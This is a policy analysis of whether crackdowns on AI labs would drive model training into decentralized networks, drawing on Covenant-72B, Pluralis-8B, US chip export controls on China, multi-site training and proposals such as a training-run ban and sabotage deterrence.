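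Epoch AI doubts that the fast growth will last, mainly because decentralized projects may struggle to find enough hardware. It estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and that the largest data center holds less than 2 percent of them. In principle, there is plenty of compute outside any one site. But projects have to persuade its owners to contribute, so Epoch AI looked at how much compute other decentralized networks had attracted.

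Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates the movements of proteins for medical research. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4's generation of models. This estimate may be too optimistic for AI training, because Folding@home's computers could mostly work alone, and many people joined to help with research on COVID-19.

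Bitcoin suggests a higher upper limit on how large decentralized training could become. Its miners' machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin mining chips can't train AI models, so the comparison only suggests how much investment a decentralized network might attract if it paid people well enough.

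From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that the current growth could last 3 to 6 years. But at 20-fold annual growth, runs would become that large in about 1.3 to 2.8 years. The 3-to-6-year estimate makes sense only if the maximum feasible size also rises about fivefold a year. Epoch AI does not expect decentralized runs to catch up this decade, partly because the richest companies have little reason to train this way when they can build more efficient data centers.

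### The dispute over Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, weeks after the Covenant-72B announcement, Covenant AI said it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, said the network's promise that no single entity controlled it was a lie, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people jointly controlled the keys needed to upgrade the network. Dare claimed that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked.

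Bittensor is divided into projects called subnets, which receive payments in its tokens. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, the company had platforms there for pre-training, compute supply and reinforcement learning. Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets, retiring their infrastructure and ending the team's power to moderate its own chat channels. He also said Steeves had timed large token sales to pressure the company.

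Steeves denied this the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had no power to suspend payments and had only temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism. He said he had sold some tokens tied to Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the network's upgrades.

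Steeves acknowledged that his sales had changed the payments to Covenant AI's subnets, as any sale would. So even by his account, a big enough investor could cut a project's income without special privileges.

Bittensor's main token also fell 15 percent within two hours of Covenant AI's announcement. After such a fall, for example, a participant who had been earning $110 a day in tokens and paying $100 to rent chips would earn only $93.50, and would have a reason to leave even if nobody had ordered the run to stop.

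### Who can stop a run

The dispute showed how much a run can depend on a few people even when anyone can join. It did not test whether the run could survive a break with Bittensor, because Covenant AI had already finished training the model. Covenant AI also steered the training, adjusting how quickly the model learned when fewer participants than planned were contributing and again when progress stalled.

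Pluralis-8B depended even more on its organizer. The table compares who did the main jobs in each run.

| Job | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting participants | Bittensor's registration system | Pluralis Research |
| Deciding whose updates to use | A validator | Pluralis Research's admission rules |
| Combining updates | Every participant | Pluralis Research's machines |
| Holding the whole model | Every participant | Pluralis Research |

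Avraham and colleagues split Pluralis-8B into seven stages, with each machine holding one. Over 40 days, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run still achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a central cluster. But contributors could host only the five middle stages. The company ran the first and last stages itself and kept four machines in each middle stage.

A program called the Authorizer gave every machine a short-lived digital pass, and the company could remove a machine by refusing to renew its pass. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized, though they want future runs to work without a central organizer. They also write that no single party ever has the complete model, which was true of the contributors, but the company could have assembled it because it had machines in all seven stages and saved copies of their work.

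A court order against Pluralis Research could therefore have ended Pluralis-8B, much as one ended Napster, and left the contributors with fragments that were useless on their own. An order against Covenant AI might also have stopped Covenant-72B, but each participant had a full copy of the model and could have tried to continue with others. They would have needed another validator and probably another source of payment. Covenant AI has published the finished model and several earlier versions, so stopping the network now would not take them out of circulation.

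Pluralis Research's *Overview* says that training should slow down instead of stopping if a government revokes cloud computing contracts at short notice. Pluralis-8B would have needed changes to do this, because its first and last stages ran on cloud machines. The company has not yet built its planned defenses against participants who join to sabotage a run.

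## How AI developers have moved under pressure so far

No government has yet cracked down directly on frontier AI training. The closest test is the American effort to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. Electricity shortages, which carry no threat of punishment, have also changed where companies train their models.

### Five responses to the chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A year later it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from ordering the chips through overseas affiliates, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). The table shows how Chinese developers have responded.

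| Response | What changed | Who can stop the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Buying permitted chips | Chip model and time of purchase | The developer |
| Renting chips abroad | Place | The developer or the data center's owner |
| Using smuggled chips | Source of chips | The developer |
| Using Chinese chips | Source of chips | The developer |
| Training with less compute | Method | The developer |

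In every row, one company still controls the run. The controls displaced development in several ways but did not decentralize it.

### Permitted chips

Some developers bought chips while they could. Jacobs reported in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that DeepSeek built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the 2025 bans and kept training inside China. This was displacement in time, and it works only until the chips become outdated.

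Other developers relied on less powerful chips that the US still allowed. Nvidia designed one, the H20, specifically for China, but the US government tightened controls on it in April 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy, replacing a presumption of refusal for certain exports with case-by-case review. The government approved some sales of the stronger H200, but by November Nvidia was "no longer shipping" it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Developers that depend on permitted chips can therefore lose their supply if US policy changes or Nvidia stops shipping them.

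### Renting chips abroad

The 2023 rules covered chips exported to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the leading importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of their training to data centers in Singapore and Malaysia.

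This looks like the balloon effect in the cocaine trade, with demand falling in one country and rising in its neighbors. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

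An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

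At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is five times the compute used for Covenant-72B, but only about 1/190 of what xAI used for Grok 4. In principle, a developer could rent a little compute in each of 190 data centers. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring and warn that it is hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. The new rule accounts for it by adding together the capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing work.

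The government also claims that renting such compute to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. The companies, like the volunteers who ran OpenNap servers, had guessed how much they needed to change to stay within the law, and they may have been wrong.

Early signs suggest the rule will slow some developers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said everyone in China would have less advanced compute and that the company's training schedule would probably suffer. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports a source's warning that Zhipu's next model, due in November, might slip to 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

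These are predictions from the rule's first weeks. Some data centers already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, and the government may grant some of the applications. Industry insiders also said Chinese companies were looking for access to American and European data centers through local firms with no obvious ties to China, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. If that worked, the customers would be harder to identify, but the training would still take place in large data centers.

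### Smuggled chips

The same insiders said smuggling has been large enough to supply several big computing clusters in China, some with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, but falls far short of what Chinese developers need. People familiar with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, told the Journal that the company had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to reach China.

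The known prosecutions are much smaller. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI Watcher* (2026), a machine-written news digest and therefore a weak source, reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over $170 million of Nvidia chips.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, they may have rented chips abroad instead of using smuggled ones. Either way, the developers wanted the chips for large clusters, because the chips are most useful there.

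### Chinese chips

Training on domestic chips is the response most likely to make Chinese developers harder to pressure. DeepSeek has been training its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen models on chips it had designed itself.

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, still far fewer than customers wanted, partly because the US also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. Huawei has put many of its chips in one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia, but that center has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the US.

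Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, in clusters of hundreds of thousands. Using more chips means exchanging more data between them, so weaker chips give a developer, if anything, a stronger reason to keep them close together.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the switch to widen the performance gap with American models at first, but to make China's industry less vulnerable to supply restrictions later. That outcome would fit one part of the hydra claim, that survivors are harder to deter, but it would not involve decentralization. The consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

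### Training with less compute

DeepSeek-V3, the model from the earlier bandwidth example, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those, its training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is an eighteenth of what it would have taken if every token had used every parameter. Scarce chips made this saving more valuable, but companies with plenty of chips wanted it too. Meta designed Llama 4 Behemoth to use 288 billion of its 2 trillion parameters at a time, according to Epoch AI.

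Another shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model and attributes them to changes in the model's design. A developer that relies on distillation becomes dependent on a central service, because the owner of the stronger model can close the developer's account.

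Developers have also taken compute away from their customers. In November 2026 DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free more of its chips for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said their research had repeatedly slowed over the previous year, partly because they were short of compute.

It is hard to say how much of that shortage the controls caused. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan blamed both the controls and a lack of money. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese developers would probably have had fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. Chan estimated that their best models were several months or more behind.

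### Why decentralized training didn't help

No large Chinese developer appears to have turned to decentralized training because of the controls. One reason is that the controls made chips scarce and, as Kryś and colleagues point out, low-communication methods such as DiLoCo don't reduce the compute a model needs.

The largest volunteer and token-funded training runs have been far too small to replace a rented data center, though volunteers could in theory contribute chips from countries where the controls don't apply. A company that relied on volunteers would also have to trust strangers with its unreleased model.

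Linking a developer's own sites is more practical. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese computing network that opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities, supposedly with 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl is a vendor, and outsiders would need to test the efficiency figure. Even if the figure is accurate, a company that used the network to combine its scattered chips would be doing multi-site training, not decentralized training.

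### Power shortages and multi-site training

American companies have adopted multi-site training without facing this kind of chip shortage. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, the largest training runs used well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and forecasts for 2030 reached 5 gigawatts or more. Few places can supply that much, and in the US, requests to connect a site of 200 megawatts or more to the grid were taking over 55 months.

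Several smaller sites can use spare electricity in different places. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they used less power for about 22 hours a year, when demand was highest. Utilities may also prefer smaller customers, because a company that orders several gigawatts and then goes bankrupt could leave them with power lines nobody needs.

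OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away. Google was upgrading the sites with fast fiber connections, according to the firm. Nvidia used about 3,000 chips to train a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, and kept over 96 percent of the speed it had achieved in a single data center.

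By 2026 companies were selling multi-site training as a product. DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two clusters 52 miles apart to get around the power limits of a single site. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* also lists cooling and physical space as reasons for linking sites, and Google DeepMind (2026) adds resilience to hardware failures.

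None of these companies was escaping a crackdown. If multi-site training grows after a crackdown, power shortages could explain much of the growth. Epoch AI expects companies to keep building the largest single sites they can and to link distant sites only when they have no better option, because a single site is simpler to run and can use training methods that need fast connections.

### The Texas pause

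In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centers. The pause exempted sites that generate their own power and sites outside the ERCOT grid, which serves most of the state. A developer could therefore avoid the pause by changing how it got electricity or where it built, and would still own the data center.

Whether projects actually moved is harder to establish, because companies were already generating their own power. The first stages of xAI's Colossus and Meta's Orion used hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power, which Epoch AI describes as a way to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A self-powered site announced in Texas after August might therefore have been self-powered anyway. A developer that withdrew a request to join the ERCOT grid and built the same capacity elsewhere would be better evidence. The exemption for self-powered sites may also do little for the largest projects,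 since Epoch AI knew of no planned data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

### Two clusters 9,000 miles apart

In November 2026 the AI company Core Automation carried out a training run across two clusters about 9,000 miles apart. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a round trip between them would take at least 145 milliseconds. If the clusters exchanged results after every 5 seconds of work, the distance alone would add only about 3 percent to the training time. Limited bandwidth is usually a bigger obstacle.

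Clusters that far apart are almost certainly in different countries, so one country's police could not seize both. Multi-site training can therefore make a run harder to stop by force, but it doesn't make the company any harder to threaten. A court with power over the company could still order it to stop, and losing one of two clusters would remove a large part of its compute.

### How a crackdown would differ

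A crackdown makes it riskier to run a central service, which is why some operators in the earlier simple model decentralized. Export controls on chips mostly raised the cost of compute instead, and Chinese companies could still train openly at home with their government's support. They had little reason to decentralize even if the hydra claim is true, so the fact that they didn't is only weak evidence against it.

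Power shortages are an even weaker test of whether crackdowns push AI training into decentralized forms, because nobody faces a penalty. The Texas pause affected new grid connections, not model training, and developers could still build elsewhere.

The Chinese case is more useful as evidence about relocation. When developers lost access to chips at home, they rented large data centers in nearby countries, and when the US moved to close that route, they began looking farther away. A crackdown by one country would leave its developers with similar options. If the main countries with large data centers acted together, relocation would be much harder, and none of these cases shows what developers would do then.

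## Whether a crackdown on AI labs would produce decentralized training

American chip controls did not push Chinese developers into decentralized training, but the controls were not a crackdown on AI companies as such. The argument that a real crackdown would have this effect has four premises:

1. Pressure makes large central clusters too costly or risky to run.
2. Developers still want the model.
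3. They can afford a decentralized substitute.
4. The substitute is harder to deter than the company it replaces.

All four conditions have to be true of the same developers. Even if each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 24 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Much also depends on whether governments require developers to report large training runs, ban the runs or threaten to sabotage them.

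### Reporting rules

Reporting rules put little pressure on a large developer. The EU's AI Act requires risk assessments and incident reports for general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. California's SB 53 covers developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about 30,000 times that much. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a training run among just eight copies of a model raises its compute needs by half. A developer that decentralized to avoid these rules would therefore spend far more than it saved.

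A developer could lie about its compute. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that developers can work out from a compute threshold how small to make each piece of a training run to avoid the rule. He did not expect the leading AI companies to do this, but worried that someone else might. He also warned that attempts to control AI could drive much of its development "into the dark", as in the War on Drugs.

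Ball mostly used "decentralized training" to mean training across multiple sites, and he thought a volunteer network of home computers was unlikely. His argument is therefore that training would become less visible, not that it would lose a central owner. A developer that hides the size of its training run can still end up in court if an employee or a cloud company reports it.

### A ban on large training runs

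A treaty could put much more pressure on developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI team chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit.

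Such a ban would stop frontier companies from using their clusters as they do now, but it would also restrict decentralized training. The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones as manufacturers made them. Nobody could gather chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in total. The treaty would also restrict research that advances frontier AI or makes compliance harder to verify, which could include research on decentralized training.

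In the earlier model of an operator's choice, a crackdown leads to decentralization because it makes the central form much riskier while barely affecting the decentralized one. A treaty that covered chips as well as companies would shrink that difference in risk.

A crackdown by one country would leave centralized clusters running in other countries. Scher and colleagues think that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused but did not enforce the pause worldwide, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That developer would not need to decentralize, and American developers might be able to move to its country.

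### The threat of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system in which states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate every rival, so those rivals would try to disable the project before it succeeded.

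The attacks could escalate from covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centers. One trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, but MAIM relies on stopping the project in advance rather than retaliating afterward. A state that expects its rivals to wreck the project has less reason to start it.

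The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can find an AI project and seriously damage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that large pretraining runs could be fairly easy targets. Several critics doubt that AI development will stay so concentrated. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a developer could move training to another site after an attack, or spread it out so that no single strike would stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, hardware and distributed computing will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing beyond the current frontier.

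MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that saboteurs would struggle to reach different kinds of hardware run by different organizations, so they would probably slow a project without ending it. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of its potential targets. In the war games the paper describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted development. A few games are weak evidence, since the players and organizers have to guess how well sabotage would work.

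Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a spy agency with many labs and sites to watch could miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. MAIM's proponents have suggested that AI tools could help with verification once development becomes less centralized, but Arnold objects that those tools don't exist yet.

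Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Protecting them against attack would also take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralized so that each project remained vulnerable. MIRI would prefer to set the threshold earlier, when a country manufactures advanced chips or gathers them in data centers.

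Even if the critics are right, most of them describe a state or company spreading out its own hardware, or a country with many separate labs, rather than decentralized training. A government racing to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to invite strangers to help train it, since a rival's spies could join, copy the model and submit harmful updates. The threat of sabotage is therefore more likely to lead to multi-site training or well-defended data centers than to decentralized training.

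### Who would still want to train a model

A listed company such as Alphabet or Meta would have little reason to continue training through a decentralized network. It could not openly sell a model that it had trained illegally, and if every participant held a full copy, as in Covenant-72B, the company would have nothing exclusive to sell. Any of its shareholders or thousands of employees could also report it. It would probably comply, lobby against the rules or try to move to a friendlier country.

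Some developers may be racing mainly because they expect someone else to build superintelligence if they don't. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part. A ban would weaken this motive if developers trusted it, but could strengthen it if they suspected rivals of breaking it.

States may have the strongest reasons to continue training. If a government believes that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world, MIRI doubts that the threat of a delay would deter it. But a state has the best alternative to decentralizing, because it can protect a central cluster on its own territory from courts and police, and may be able to defend it from attack.

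Start-ups that already work on decentralized training would be the quickest to use it. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known ones had raised a total of about $145 million, roughly 1/550 of what Microsoft spent on AI that year. One of the start-ups' goals was to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but Covenant-72B, a model that finished training after that date, was far below that level. These start-ups are registered companies with known founders and investors, so a court could order them to stop, as one did with Napster.

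Volunteers might carry on out of conviction, as Freenet's designer was willing to do. Folding@home, a volunteer medical research project, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, but a banned AI project would probably attract fewer volunteers, especially if governments had justified the ban by warning that AI might cause human extinction.

The developers with the most hardware therefore have the best alternatives to decentralizing, while the people most willing to decentralize have very little hardware.

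Ordinary users might not support an illegal project either if legal AI remained good enough. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let people keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe. Access to these models could reduce demand for a banned one, much as Spotify reduced music piracy, but it would do less to satisfy people who wanted capabilities that the legal models lacked.

### Whether they could afford it

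Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate compute, think fears about dispersed training are overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, even for a run spread across several sites. Governments could monitor those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent a lot of compute. A developer that built its own network of data centers would also need large fiber-optic cables between them, which would be hard to install in secret.

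These points are more convincing about multi-site training than about a network of small contributors. The article's main example of low-communication training was a model with only 10 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Covenant-72B.

In the same article, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, said that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers. In a later review, Epoch AI was more optimistic about training over slow connections. It doubted that decentralized training would catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because it would be hard to get enough chips.

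Better methods may not close the gap, because the largest companies can use them too. Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to keep their lead, partly because they can afford the best hardware. Ultra-fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a single well-funded developer using ordinary internet connections would pay about three times as much for a 10^25 FLOP run as it would in one place. The estimated hardware cost rises from $31 million at that scale to $3.8 billion at 10^26 FLOP. These figures are extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model to models up to 300 times the size and up to 250 times as many copies, so they are especially uncertain at the upper end.

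If costs do rise that steeply, a decentralized substitute is much more affordable well below the frontier than at it.

### Why a smaller model could still matter

A decentralized network can undermine a ban without catching up with the frontier, by training a model the ban was supposed to prevent. Being 1,000 times behind the frontier offers little reassurance if the legal limit is itself hundreds of times below the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half the compute allowed by Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a run slightly more than twice as large would exceed the limit.

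A network can also reach a given capability later, when doing so takes less compute. Ball noted that 18 months after the launch of GPT-4, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on key tests. Those tests may not cover everything GPT-4 could do, but the results suggest how quickly compute requirements can fall.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and better methods cut that by two-thirds every year. A network that could manage 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about the size of Covenant-72B, would be 200 times too small. Without growing at all, it would reach the capability in

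ln(200) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.8 years

If the network also grew fivefold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of 15 each year and close in about two years. Limits on chips and research would slow both trends, but a network that still seemed far behind could reach the capability before regulators were ready.

Epoch AI thinks models trained in a decentralized way could escape regulation only up to a certain size, at least if enforcement relies on training taking place in big data centers. A regulator could then stop the largest models but not the smaller ones.

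Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind and society can develop good enough defenses. For example, companies could use stronger central models to find and fix software flaws before a weaker decentralized model could exploit them. But a ban that stopped central models from improving would remove some of this advantage, because the decentralized network could then narrow the gap.

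### Songs, weights and training runs

Sharing a song copies something that already exists and uses almost no resources, while frontier training has to create something new and occupies scarce chips for months. A hit song also stays available even if most of the people sharing it stop, but if contributors with 90 percent of the chips leave a training run, the rest need about ten times as long to finish.

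Open weights, the published parameters of a trained model, are much more like a song. Sending a copy of a 671-billion-parameter model at 60 megabits per second would take about two days, but the sender only has to do it once. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch open weights once they are released.

The table compares what people can do with and without large clusters.

| Activity | What it uses up | Without large clusters |
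|---|---|---|
| Copying a song | Almost nothing | Continues |
| Copying released weights | Storage and internet capacity | Continues |
| Fine-tuning released weights | Typically under 1% of pretraining compute | Continues on a smaller scale |
| Running a model (inference) | Computing power for every answer | Continues for some individuals, but not for a large public service |
| Pretraining a frontier model | Scarce chips for months | Stops, unless a decentralized network can replace the cluster |

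Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for instance to improve its coding or remove its refusals. One percent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly what Pluralis-8B used. Decentralized networks therefore already have enough computing power for fine-tuning at that scale, although many contributors' machines couldn't hold a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

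Decentralized training may still give disappointing results. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. It is unclear whether decentralization was the cause, because the problem could lie in this kind of reinforcement learning more generally.

Regulators could also intervene at the inference stage. Kryś and colleagues point out that even after a model's weights are released, using it on a large scale takes specialized chips that most people can't afford and that usually sit in central clusters. A wealthy hobbyist could run one copy at home, but running thousands of copies at once, such as for a big cyberattack, would take far more hardware. Developers are working on decentralized inference too, which could weaken this control.

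For now, open weights are a much better option than decentralized training for anyone who wants a powerful model that no company can switch off. Many leading Chinese developers release their weights, so Chan's April 2026 estimate of their lag suggests that open models are probably at least several months behind the frontier. Covenant-72B, which was trained in a decentralized way, only roughly matched a model from 2023.

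But the best open models came from large central clusters. If a crackdown closed those clusters, or if developers stopped publishing weights, people could keep the existing models but would get few new ones. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training could become especially important in that case. A crackdown might then give people a new reason to pretrain models together, though they would still need the chips.

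### Whether the substitute would be harder to deter

Kryś and colleagues worry most about a network whose machines coordinate directly with one another. If such a network trained or ran a dangerous model, there might be no obvious person to hold responsible and no single place from which to shut it down. No large run has yet worked this way, since even Covenant-72B needed a validator.

*Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a position paper, argues instead that decentralized training would reduce the risk from frontier models. That could be true if each machine held only part of the model, because worried contributors could stop the model by leaving in large numbers. Their leaving would not stop it if anyone had saved a complete copy.

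Governments would also find it harder to detect a run with no large data center. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But those results came from cooperating cloud services, and accuracy falls when a run is spread across several providers. Ansari warns that if training over separate sites continues to scale, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs by physical means.

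Chips that count their own operations could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common. Even if work began today, that would take up 5.5 to 8 years of the decade. Most of the tools a treaty would need are at a similarly early stage.

Rahman recommends other methods that don't depend on spotting a large building: whistleblower protection, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on how much compute and memory people can keep in unregistered clusters. Chip tracking would be particularly useful against decentralized training, which is less efficient and so needs more chips for the same result.

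Even a small risk of seizure might also deter contributors who own expensive servers. Suppose the owner of a $400,000 server, like those used for Covenant-72B, expects to make $3,000 from a three-month run. A 1 percent chance that police will seize the server is an expected loss of $4,000, which is more than the owner expects to make. Thousands of home users would be harder to pursue, but each would contribute much less computing power.

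Home users could become more useful as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs less communication than pretraining. Transformer warns that this could leave governments with fewer large facilities and cables to monitor, although Erdil cautioned that researchers did not yet understand the new methods well.

Milton Mueller, whose view Ansari discusses, argues that governments could regulate AI compute as a whole only with total control over distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. But they may not need total control to stop a particular training run. If they scared off the owners of most of its chips, the remaining chips might take years to finish the run, and the model could be out of date by then.

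Deterrence would be much weaker if most contributors lived in a country that tolerated the project, as Russia seems to have tolerated some darknet markets. But a developer in such a country could probably build a central cluster instead, which would be cheaper and faster than recruiting strangers over the internet.
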